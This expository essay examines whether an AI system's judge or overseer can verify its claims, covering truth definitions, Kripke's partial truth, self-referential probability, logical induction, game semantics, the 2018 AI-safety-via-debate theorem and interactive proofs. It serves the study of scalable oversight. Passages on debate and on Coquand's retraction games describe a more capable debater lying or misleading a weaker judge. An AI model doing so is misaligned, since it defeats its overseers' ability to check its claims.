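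In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev (2025) argues that no set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt (Theorems 2 and 3) and that there are truths no AI system can verify (Theorems 4 and 5). The proofs adapt Gregory Chaitin's argument about statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n". For large n, a proof checker cannot confirm any of these statements. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the x in question, which would make the statement false. The argument therefore rests on unprovability and does not use Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

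Theorem 3 is the guardrail result for systems that limit prompt length. Its proof, which Theorem 5 reuses, splits into two cases, one of which is flawed. In that case, short programs produce all the relevant prompts, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm this false statement as the unprovable truth that the theorem promises. The conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow in either case, because the unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is useless, but it lets no harmful prompt through.

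## A judge who shares the system's language

The theorems of Rice, Gödel and Chaitin limit judges whatever language they use. To isolate the limits that come from language alone, suppose that the judge speaks exactly the language in which the system makes its claims. By Tarski's theorem, this judge cannot define truth for that language. Logicians have found several substitutes for a truth definition, which differ in what the judge has to give up.

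### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

The language of arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences below a fixed level of complexity. Logicians usually measure complexity by counting quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". They don't count bounded quantifiers, such as "for every number below 11", which range only over the numbers below some limit. Anyone can check a sentence with no other quantifiers by going through finitely many cases.

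Every sentence of arithmetic has an equivalent in which the unbounded quantifiers stand in front, in alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is". A sentence with n blocks is $\Pi_n$ if it begins with "for every" and $\Sigma_n$ if it begins with "there is". Thanks to Gödel numbering, claims about programs fall into these classes too:

- "This program never prints a forbidden answer" is $\Pi_1$. For every number k, the program prints no forbidden answer in its first k steps.
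- "This program stops on every input" is $\Pi_2$. For every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped.
- "This program's error settles below any tolerance" is $\Pi_3$. For every tolerance there is a step such that at every later step the error is smaller.

For each n, arithmetic has one formula that defines truth for $\Sigma_n$ sentences and another for $\Pi_n$ sentences. The construction starts with sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded. For example, "11 is prime" means that 11 is greater than 1 and that no two numbers below 11 have 11 as their product. To evaluate it, we fill in a finite table of 121 products and the truth values that follow from them. Arithmetic can encode any finite table as a number, so the formula $\mathrm{Tr}_0(x)$ can state that some number encodes a correct table for x that ends in "true". Tarski's explicit definition needed a variable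 for an infinite relation, but here the relation is finite, so a variable for numbers is enough.

This ground level is the laborious part. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7*, a blog post on the construction, notes that Richard Kaye's textbook takes nineteen pages to reach it and then a quarter of a page to define all the higher levels. Each higher level adds a quantifier. Write $F(a)$ for the result of putting the numeral for a in place of the variable v in $F(v)$. Then

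$$\mathrm{Tr}_{\Pi_{n+1}}(\ulcorner \forall v\, F(v) \urcorner) \;\text{ means: for every number } a,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{\Sigma_n}(\ulcorner F(a) \urcorner)$$

$$\mathrm{Tr}_{\Sigma_{n+1}}(\ulcorner \exists v\, F(v) \urcorner) \;\text{ means: there is a number } a \text{ such that } \mathrm{Tr}_{\Pi_n}(\ulcorner F(a) \urcorner)$$

where both $\mathrm{Tr}_{\Sigma_0}$ and $\mathrm{Tr}_{\Pi_0}$ are $\mathrm{Tr}_0$.

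Let $S$ be the sentence "for every x there is a prime p larger than x". It has two blocks and begins with "for every", so it is $\Pi_2$. The definition unpacks in three steps:

1. $\mathrm{Tr}_{\Pi_2}(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ holds if and only if, for every number a, $\mathrm{Tr}_{\Sigma_1}$ holds of the sentence "there is a prime p larger than a".
2. That holds if and only if, for every a, there is a number b such that $\mathrm{Tr}_0$ holds of the sentence "b is prime and larger than a". For a = 10, the number b = 11 will do, and the table of 121 products confirms it.
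3. By the definition of $\mathrm{Tr}_0$, this holds if and only if for every a there is a prime b larger than a, which is $S$ again.

Peano arithmetic proves the resulting equivalence and a similar one for every other $\Pi_2$ sentence. As with Tarski's full definition, the judge still has to find out whether $S$ is true. Euclid's argument proves $S$ without mentioning truth (multiply all the primes up to a, add 1, and take any prime factor of the result).

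*Varieties of truth definitions* (Gruza and Łełyk, 2023) describes a known variant that counts how deeply a sentence nests its logical operations. Its formula for depth n applies the formula for depth n − 1 to the parts of the sentence, following Tarski's clauses. Counting blocks usually covers more sentences with a lower number. For example, the axiom "for all x, y and z, either z = 0 or x is not less than y or xz < yz" has depth 6 but only one block.

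When n is at least 1, the truth definition for $\Sigma_n$ sentences is itself a $\Sigma_n$ formula, and likewise for $\Pi_n$. The judge therefore needs no more quantifier alternations than the claims have, and no variable of higher type. Tarski's theorem allows this because the $\Sigma_n$ sentences do not include all their own negations. If we try to build the liar from $\mathrm{Tr}_{\Sigma_n}$, we get a sentence that amounts to "I am not a true $\Sigma_n$ sentence". This sentence is true because it begins with a negation and so is not a $\Sigma_n$ sentence.

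No formula of arithmetic can combine the definitions for all n, because it would define truth for all of arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. The judge cannot write "there is an n such that x is true according to the nth definition", because n is not a variable in these formulas. It determines how many quantifiers each formula has, so the formulas grow without limit, and joining them all would take an infinitely long formula. Arithmetic can describe the series, since a simple program computes the Gödel number of the nth formula from n. But to use that number, the judge would have to state that the nth formula is *true* of x, which requires the truth definition that the judge was trying to construct.

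Within a fixed level, a judge can even certify a whole system with one sentence. Suppose all the claims that matter are $\Pi_2$ and the system S derives them from fixed axioms. The judge can write

$$\forall x\, \big(x \text{ is } \Pi_2 \text{ and } S \text{ proves } x \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Tr}_{\Pi_2}(x)\big)$$

in the language of arithmetic. If S is Peano arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem a proof of this sentence needs stronger axioms, but it doesn't need a richer language.

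### Kripke's partial truth predicate

Limiting complexity works badly for claims about truth itself. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) gives an example. John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, each use of "false" belongs to a fixed level and applies only to sentences at lower levels, so at most one of the two assertions can apply to the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. If any of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate are also false, Dean's assertion is true. A judge and an AI system that comment on each other's reliability are in the same position.

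Kripke's language has a single truth predicate $T$ that applies to all its sentences, including those that contain $T$, but some sentences have no truth value. The rules for combining sentences come from the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not F" is true if F is false, false if F is true, and otherwise has no value. "F or G" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value. "There is an x such that F(x)" is true if F is true of at least one thing, false if F is false of everything, and otherwise has no value.

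Kripke builds the interpretation of $T$ in stages:

- At stage 0, $T$ has no settled application to any sentence. Sentences without $T$, such as "snow is white", already have their ordinary truth values.
- At stage 1, $T$ holds of every sentence that was true at stage 0 and fails of every sentence that was false. So "'snow is white' is true" becomes true.
- Each later stage applies the same step to the stage before it. After all the finite stages comes a stage that collects their results. Only there can a sentence such as "every sentence in the series 'snow is white', ''snow is white' is true', and so on, is true" get its value.

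Under Kleene's rules, filling a gap never changes a sentence's existing value. The set of sentences with a value can therefore only grow, and because the language has a fixed set of sentences, this growth must stop at some stage. Kripke calls that stage a fixed point. At a fixed point, $T(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ is true exactly when $S$ is true and false exactly when $S$ is false, for every sentence $S$ of the language.

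The liar sentence never gets a value. It has none at stage 0, because it contains $T$. If it has no value at one stage, $T$ remains unsettled for it at the next, so it still has no value there. The sentence "this sentence is true" also has no value in the smallest fixed point. But if someone stipulates at the start that it is true, or that it is false, the construction reaches another fixed point that respects the choice, whereas no such stipulation works for the liar.

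For ordinary claims, a judge loses nothing by using this language. The formula "x contains no $T$, and $T(x)$" defines truth without gaps for the language we started with. Kripke shows that similar formulas, using only $T$, recover every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy.

A judge who shares the system's language can withhold a verdict on the liar but cannot truly state in that language that the liar lacks a truth value. Kripke's construction never makes the liar true, so in that sense it isn't true. But writing "the liar is not true" in the shared language produces the liar itself, which has no truth value. Kripke states such facts in set theory, where he also carries out the construction, and concedes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" is still with us.

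One can repair this by making $T$ false of every sentence it isn't already true of, which Kripke calls closing off. The judge can then assert that the liar is not true. But the language is now classical, and its ordinary rules make the liar true even though $T$ is false of it. So $T$ no longer defines truth for the language that contains it, and a correct definition again needs a metalanguage.

A judge also could not run this construction. Kripke reports that when the starting language is that of arithmetic, the construction continues far beyond the finite stages, up to the first ordinal that no program can describe. The final $T$ covers all of arithmetical truth and more, so no program can list the sentences it holds of.

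### Truth as a primitive term

Instead of constructing an interpretation, a judge can add "true" to the language as an undefined term and lay down axioms for it, an approach Tarski had mentioned in passing. What the judge can prove this way depends on the axioms. T-sentences alone yield no new theorems about numbers, as in Heck's example, and are too weak to prove many general statements about truth. For example, they imply for each individual sentence of arithmetic that either it or its negation is true, but they do not imply the generalization that this holds for all such sentences.

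The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes a stronger set of axioms that turns Tarski's clauses into general laws. For all sentences A and B of arithmetic, "not A" is true if and only if A is not true, "A and B" is true if and only if both are true, and so on for the other ways of building sentences. Adding these compositional axioms to Peano arithmetic still yields no new theorems about numbers.

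That changes if the judge may also use "true" in proofs by induction. Consider the statement "every proof with at most k lines ends in a true sentence". The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so if the statement holds for k, it holds for k + 1. By induction, everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true. This is soundness for sentences of any complexity, and it implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So a judge who has the system's axioms, the word "true" and induction for statements containing that word can certify the whole system.

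Seemingly harmless principles can have the same strength. One is that if an "or" sentence is true, however many parts it has, at least one of its parts is true. The compositional axioms imply this for any particular number of parts, but not for all numbers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians proved in 2024 that adding the general principle makes it possible to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. The converse principle, that an "or" sentence is true if one of its parts is, adds no theorems about numbers.

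This method requires a new word, since no formula of arithmetic could replace it. But if the system gets the word too, the judge's language is no richer than the system's. There is also no smallest addition that would do. Gruza and Łełyk count any finite list of axioms as a truth definition if it proves every T-sentence of arithmetic for some formula, whatever new vocabulary it uses. They recount a result that for each such definition there is a strictly weaker one that still works. A developer therefore couldn't specify "slightly richer than arithmetic" as the least a judge must have.

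So far, these axioms cover only sentences without the word "true". A judge who wants to apply the word to all sentences of the extended language would naturally want two laws: "not A" is true if and only if A is not true, and "A is true" is true if and only if A is true. Because of the liar sentence, no consistent theory that includes basic facts about syntax can keep both.

A theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard keeps the law for "not", and all its theorems purely about numbers are correct. But for a certain formula F, it proves that F holds of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on, and also that F fails of some number. The theory therefore cannot be true of the ordinary numbers, even though no contradiction can be derived from it in finitely many steps.

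The Kripke–Feferman theory keeps the law for "is true" and uses classical logic to describe fixed points like Kripke's. Some versions add the axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true. These versions prove that neither the liar nor its negation is true. But "the liar is not true" is equivalent to the liar, so they prove the liar as well. A judge who adopted these axioms would have to assert the liar and also deny that it is true.

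### Probabilities that refer to themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. The four were dissatisfied with languages like Kripke's, in which many reasonable questions about a reasoner's own beliefs have no answer and no predicate picks out the sentences without a truth value. They argued that a reasoner is already uncertain about most meaningful assertions, so little is lost if a few more get probabilities between 0 and 1.

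They add a symbol $P$ to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities, including their own. They then look for a function $P$ that gives each sentence of the extended language a number from 0 to 1. The function must be coherent. It gives 1 to whatever the axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute, and the probability of A is always the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". It must also be right about itself, in the following sense. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers a and b,

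$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\ulcorner a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b \urcorner) = 1$$

This is the reflection principle. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, then $P$ is certain that it does.

The test case is a diagonal sentence $\pi$ that is equivalent to "the probability of $\pi$ is below 0.5". If $P(\pi)$ were 0.3, it would lie strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, so by reflection $P$ would assign probability 1 to the claim that $P(\pi)$ lies in that range, and hence to the claim that it is below 0.5. The second claim is equivalent to $\pi$, so $P(\pi)$ would have to be 1. If $P(\pi)$ were 0.7, $P$ would assign probability 1 to the claim that $P(\pi)$ is above 0.6, so $P(\pi)$ would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5.

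The argument stops working at exactly 0.5, because every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides. So $P$ gives probability 1 to "$P(\pi)$ is between 0.499 and 0.501", and likewise for any closer limits around 0.5, but it gives only probability 0.5 to "$P(\pi)$ is below 0.5". That matches the probability it gives $\pi$, as coherence requires. If the reflection principle also covered exact values, $P$ would have to give probability 1 to "$P(\pi)$ is exactly 0.5". It would then give $\pi$ probability 0 instead of 0.5, so no value of $P(\pi)$ would be consistent.

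Anyone who can see the exact value of $P(\pi)$ knows more than $P$ can express with certainty. The value is 0.5, which is not below 0.5, so $\pi$ is false. A judge whose verdicts followed $P$ would remain undecided about $\pi$.

The uncertainty also has an odd consequence for quantifiers. If a number is below 0.5, it is below 0.5 − 1/n for some whole number n. So $P$ assigns probability at least 0.5 to the sentence "there is an n such that $P(\pi)$ is below 0.5 − 1/n", but for each particular n it assigns probability 0 to "$P(\pi)$ is below 0.5 − 1/n". This is coherent only because $P$ gives weight to non-standard interpretations of the language, with infinitely large numbers n and hence infinitely small differences 1/n.

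Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, describes an even worse case in the same construction. For one formula, $P$ assigns probability 1 to the claim that some number satisfies it, and also, for every n, probability 1 to the claim that none of the first n numbers does. This is a serious defect for a judge who has to evaluate claims of the form "there is an input on which this system fails". Campbell-Moore proposes a theory modelled on Kripke's, in which some sentences get only a range of probabilities, possibly the whole range from 0 to 1. This avoids the problem with quantifiers if the underlying probabilities are well behaved, but a judge may get no useful number for some sentences.

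The 2013 proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that a suitable $P$ exists, but the theorem gives no algorithm for finding it. The proof pairs each candidate function with a set of coherent functions. A coherent function is in the set if it assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places one of the candidate's values in an open interval. The theorem implies that some candidate belongs to its own set, and that candidate satisfies the reflection principle.

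The reflection principle is a statement about $P$, made from outside $P$. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, proves that any coherent $P$ that satisfies the principle must assign probability zero to the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". So a judge of this kind could be right about each of its own verdicts, to within any margin of error, however small, while assigning probability zero to the general principle that describes this accuracy.

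### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that does something similar. On each day $n$, it assigns a probability $P_n(\varphi)$ to sentences $\varphi$ of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, while a separate process slowly lists theorems. Because a program computes $P_n$, the language of arithmetic already has a formula for it, so the algorithm needs no new symbol to describe its own probabilities.

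The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. Roughly, the prices must be such that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits over time. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their results from this condition. If a pattern in the truth of sentences were easy to compute and the prices never reflected it, a trader could make unlimited profits from it, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

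The self-referential sentence now has a separate version for each day. Let $\chi_n$ be equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below 0.5". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices $P_n(\chi_n)$ converge to 0.5. If the price were noticeably lower on many days, traders would buy, because the share would pay \$1, and if it were noticeably higher, they would sell. The price settles so close to 0.5 that no permitted trader can predict which side it will be on.

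The restriction to permitted traders matters because, without it, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 0.5, sell whenever it was 0.5 or more, and win about 50 cents per share every day. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this strategy by requiring each trader's purchases to change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling. As with $P(\pi)$, someone who can read the exact value has an advantage over the reasoner. After day n, though, the reasoner can also compute the exact price and learn whether $\chi_n$ was true.

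For less contrived sentences, the reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate. For any easily computed sequence of sentences, if the probability the reasoner assigns on day n lies clearly inside or clearly outside an interval, it becomes nearly certain of that fact on the same day. The paper guarantees nothing about probabilities near the edge of an interval, though this margin shrinks as n grows.

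A reasoner of this kind can also come to trust axioms stronger than its own. Suppose it uses Peano arithmetic and considers the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If set theory is consistent, then for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the reasoner becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that no proof in set theory of up to $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unimpressive by itself, because a reasoner could do this by trusting every set of axioms until someone finds a contradiction. But their algorithm also learns to distrust inconsistent axioms. Given any easily computed list of inconsistent theories, it becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that the $n$th theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

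All these guarantees hold only in the long run, and a judge can't use them to work out on which day the prices become reliable. The algorithm shows that a computable judge can have graded beliefs about all sentences of its own language, including those about itself, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as impractical, so developers couldn't use it as a judge.

### Graded verdicts on bounded claims

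Limited complexity and graded verdicts are most useful together. Suppose an AI system reasons in set theory and correctly proves that a certain program never prints a forbidden answer. The judge reasons in Peano arithmetic, which has a far less expressive language, and isn't sure that set theory is sound. But this claim is true as long as set theory is consistent. If the claim were false, the program would print a forbidden answer after some number of steps, and writing out those steps would prove that it does. That proof would also work in set theory, which would then prove both the claim and its negation.

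The judge can carry out this whole argument in Peano arithmetic, which proves that every true $\Sigma_1$ sentence has a proof, as Gruza and Łełyk recall. A coherent judge who has checked the system's proof and gives the consistency of set theory a probability of 0.99 must therefore give the claim a probability of at least 0.99.

For claims with more quantifiers, consistency is not enough. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", but it then proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will stop, which is false. To accept a $\Pi_2$ claim because the system proved it, the judge needs confidence that all the system's $\Pi_2$ theorems are true. The partial truth definition lets the judge state this in arithmetic, even when the system reasons in set theory. If the judge gives that statement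 probability q, then every $\Pi_2$ claim it sees the system prove gets probability at least q. The judge needs grounds for choosing q, such as mathematicians' long use of set theory without finding a contradiction or a false theorem about numbers, but it can state and use that statement without sharing the system's richer language.

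## Debate with ideal debaters

A judge who accepts a claim because a system proved it has to trust the system's axioms. The judge has to assume much less if a second system is trying to find fault with the claim. Logicians studied such contests long before anyone proposed them for AI. In their version, a judge who can only add and multiply can referee disputes about any sentence of arithmetic.

### The evaluation game

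The logician Jaakko Hintikka described the game in the 1960s. One player, the defender, wants a given sentence to come out true, and the other, the challenger, wants it to come out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* sets out the rules:

- At "for every x", the challenger picks a number for x. At "there is an x", the defender picks one.
- At "F and G", the challenger picks the part with which the game continues. At "F or G", the defender does.
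- At "not F", the players swap roles and continue with F.

Each move removes a quantifier or a connective, so the game ends with an equation between particular numbers. The judge checks whether the equation holds. If it does, the player who is the defender at that point wins. Otherwise, the other player wins.

Take the sentence "every number is the sum of four squares", which Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770:

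$$\forall x\,\exists a\,\exists b\,\exists c\,\exists d\;\; x = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2$$

Suppose the challenger picks 23. The defender replies with 3, 3, 2 and 1, the judge calculates 9 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 23, and the defender wins. The defender can find a reply to any other number by searching.

"Every number is the sum of three squares" is false, and the challenger can win by picking 7. The only squares up to 7 are 0, 1 and 4, and no three of them add up to 7, even with repetitions. But a careless challenger might pick 6. The defender then replies with 4 + 1 + 1 and wins the play, although the sentence is false.

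A sentence is true exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, and false exactly when the challenger has one. A winning strategy is a rule that tells a player how to answer every possible move so that the player wins every play. The result of a single play does not settle whether a sentence is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) points out.

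One of them always does, because the game has a fixed maximum length. If the challenger has no winning strategy at the start, the defender can keep the game in positions from which the challenger still has none. When the game ends in such a position, the defender has won. (For structures in general, the match with Tarski's definition of truth requires the axiom of choice. With numbers, the defender can simply take the smallest one that works.)

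### Why the game is compatible with Tarski's theorem

This may look like a way around Tarski. The judge speaks only the language of arithmetic, uses one short list of rules for all its sentences, and gives the right verdict whenever both players play perfectly. But the judge only applies the rules, and the definition of truth is in the phrase "the defender has a winning strategy". For a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w with R(x, y, z, w)", that phrase means

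$$\exists f\,\exists g\,\forall x\,\forall z\;\; R(x, f(x), z, g(x, z))$$

Here f and g are functions, so stating in general that the defender can win requires variables of a higher type, as Tarski's definition of satisfaction did.

Could we replace the functions with programs, which have numbers? Arithmetic does have a formula stating that some program, playing as the defender, wins every play of the game for sentence x. Every sentence with this property is true. If every true sentence had it, the formula would define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So there are true sentences that no program can defend against every challenge. For example:

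> For every program p there is a number s such that, for every t, if p stops after exactly t steps, then t is at most s.

This is true because if p stops, we can take s to be the number of steps it runs, and if p never stops, any s will do. But a program that always found a suitable s would solve the halting problem, since we could run p for s steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it never stops.

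A challenger who has the defender's program can beat it. The challenger picks a program p that runs the defender's program on p's own code to get the answer s, then keeps running for more than s steps before it stops. The defender loses, although the sentence is true and even provable in Peano arithmetic. Boyer and Sandu, in *Between proof and truth*, show that proofs in Peano arithmetic do not in general yield computable winning strategies for these games. A system may therefore be able to prove a claim but not defend it in this game.

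AI debaters are programs, so if the judge is also a program, the three together form one larger program. No program accepts exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A judge who only adds and multiplies can therefore be right about every sentence of arithmetic only if the debaters are more powerful than any program.

The defender does better if it can take moves back. Coquand (2009), in *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic*, considers the claim that a function f on the natural numbers takes a smallest value, meaning that there is an n such that f(n) is at most f(m) for every m. No program can find such an n for every f, because it can look up only finitely many values before answering.

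Coquand (2026), in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, gives the defender's strategy when retractions are allowed. Suppose the values of f begin 10, 8, 3, 27. The defender starts with n = 0. The challenger answers m = 1, since 8 is less than 10, so the defender switches to n = 1. The challenger answers m = 2, and the defender switches to n = 2. If the challenger now answers m = 3, the defender wins because 3 is less than 27, even if f(4) = 0 and 3 is not the true minimum. The defender always wins eventually, since a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The same approach works for the sentence about programs. The defender guesses s = 0, and if the challenger names the step t at which p stops, the defender changes the guess to t.

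But retractions are risky when the players are unequal. Coquand discusses an example by Sergei Soloviev in which f grows faster than any function the challenger can compute. The defender claims there is an x such that no y is greater than f(x). This is false, since f(x) + 1 is greater, but the challenger cannot compute f(x) + 1. The defender tries x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and eventually the challenger's y is too small. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing power can lead the other to believe a false statement.

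### Hintikka's language with its own truth definition

Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic in 1989. This language can state when the defender has a winning strategy in its own games. Its sentences can require a player to choose without using certain earlier moves, as in "for every x there is a y, chosen independently of x, such that x = y". If the only possible values are 0 and 1, the defender has no winning strategy, because any fixed y is wrong for one value of x. The challenger has none either, because the defender may happen to pick the right value. The sentence is therefore neither true nor false.

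The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these sentences express exactly what one can write as "there are functions or relations such that...", followed by an ordinary first-order formula. "The defender has a winning strategy in the game for x" can be written in this form. So when the language is about the natural numbers, it contains a formula that holds of exactly its own true sentences.

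Tarski's theorem does not forbid Hintikka's language from defining its own truth, because the theorem assumes ordinary negation, under which "not S" is true whenever S is not true. In Hintikka's language, "not" swaps the players' roles, so "not S" is true only if the challenger of S has a winning strategy. A liar sentence built with this "not" is neither true nor false. If we add ordinary negation, the language can no longer define its own truth. A judge who used Hintikka's language would be in much the same position as one who used Kripke's.

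### The 2018 debate theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to play a game of this kind in ordinary language. Two systems state their answers, then make short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never sees a full list of arguments about beaches and weather. The debate ends when one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after the second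 statement and of Alaska after the third.

To work out how much such a judge could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed that both play optimally. The table shows which yes-or-no questions q the judge can settle under these assumptions. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

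| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ... H(q, x₁, ..., xₙ) | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many | the same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE |

In the second row, one system offers evidence and the judge checks it without an opponent's help. Each further statement adds a quantifier. The names resemble those of the $\Sigma_n$ sentences of arithmetic, where each level also adds a quantifier, but here the quantifiers range only over strings of limited length. The game tree is therefore finite, so unlike in arithmetic, some program can always compute a winning strategy, though perhaps not in any feasible time.

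Irving and colleagues' theorem is the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is short, because every question in PSPACE translates into a quantified Boolean formula, a formula whose variables take only the values 0 (false) and 1 (true), with a quantifier for each variable. A small one is

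$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\;\; (x \vee y) \wedge (y \vee z) \wedge (\neg y \vee \neg z)$$

The last two brackets together require y and z to differ. Alice sets x = 1, which satisfies the first bracket whatever Bob does. Bob picks y, and Alice sets z to the opposite value. If Bob picked 0, the judge plugs in 1, 0 and 1, finds that all three brackets hold, and declares Alice the winner. The formula is true because Alice has a winning reply to each of Bob's moves.

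Moving the quantifier for z in front of the one for y makes the formula false, because Alice then has to choose z first, and Bob can set y to the same value to make one of the last two brackets false. But if Bob mistakenly picks the opposite value, Alice wins, and the judge, who sees only the three values, declares a false formula true. The judge does the same easy calculation in every case, and whether the verdict is right depends on how well the loser played.

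Suppose Alice and Bob take turns setting 100 binary variables. A winning strategy for Alice must include replies to all $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) sequences of moves Bob could make, but the judge reads only the 100 bits they set. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

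In terms of descriptive complexity, each extra statement in these debates corresponds to another block of second-order quantifiers. The judge never has to evaluate those quantifiers and only needs to check a first-order formula. It can therefore settle claims in a more expressive language than the one it works in, contrary to the argument that an overseer must be more expressive than the system it oversees.

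Debate mainly saves the judge time. A machine with polynomial memory could find the winner without any debaters by playing through every possible debate and reusing the same memory for each. This shows that debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even than P, though complexity theorists expect that it is.

### Catching a lie about prime numbers

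Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong as well, so Bob can always point to a false part, and Alice has to split that part in turn:

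1. From 51 to 100, she claims 6 up to 75 and 5 after that. Bob points to the second part.
2. From 76 to 100, she claims 2 up to 88 and 3 after that. Bob again points to the second part.
3. From 89 to 100, she claims 1 up to 94 and 2 after that.
4. From 95 to 100, she claims 1 up to 97 and 1 after that.
5. From 98 to 100, she claims that 98 and 99 are not prime but 100 is.

The judge notes that 100 = 10 × 10, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime in a different part, but some part had to include it. If she tells the truth from the start, Bob has no false part to point to.

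For a count of the primes up to $2^n$, the debate takes about n splits. The judge checks some additions and tests one number for primality, all in polynomial time. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is again around $10^{15}$ for n = 100.

The same halving method works for a long deterministic computation. Alice states what is in the computer's memory at the start, the middle and the end, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about only a single step.

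Irving and colleagues call these complexity results analogies only. They hope that in real debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical claim. It holds by construction in the prime-counting debate, because each false claim has a false part that Bob can find and the judge can eventually check. With people as judges, there is no guarantee that the opposing debater can find the false part or that the judge can check it. Later experiments have tested human judges.

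### One prover and random questions

Complexity theorists had already found a way for a judge to settle PSPACE problems without a second debater. In an interactive proof, a single prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins. IP is the class of problems that judges can settle this way with a small chance of error. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the main technique, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE.

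The technique replaces logical formulas with polynomials. When x and y are each 0 or 1, "x or y" equals x + y − xy. Three of the four assignments make "x or y" true, so the sum of this polynomial over all four is 3. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4, and the judge calculates modulo 101.

The judge first asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 with x left open. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends something else, such as the constant 2. The judge then sets x to a random number from 0 to 100, say 57. The correct value there is 58, but the prover has committed to 2, so it has to lie again about the remaining polynomial in y. The judge draws another random number for y and calculates x + y − xy directly.

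In this example, the judge accepts only straight lines as answers, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. So the prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection on each of the two random draws, and the lie succeeds less than 2% of the time. Shamir's extension handles quantified formulas by adding steps that keep the polynomials simple.

Here, the judge's random questions replace the opposing debater. Without randomness, a judge facing a single prover can decide only problems in NP, because the prover can predict every question and could write out the whole conversation in advance.

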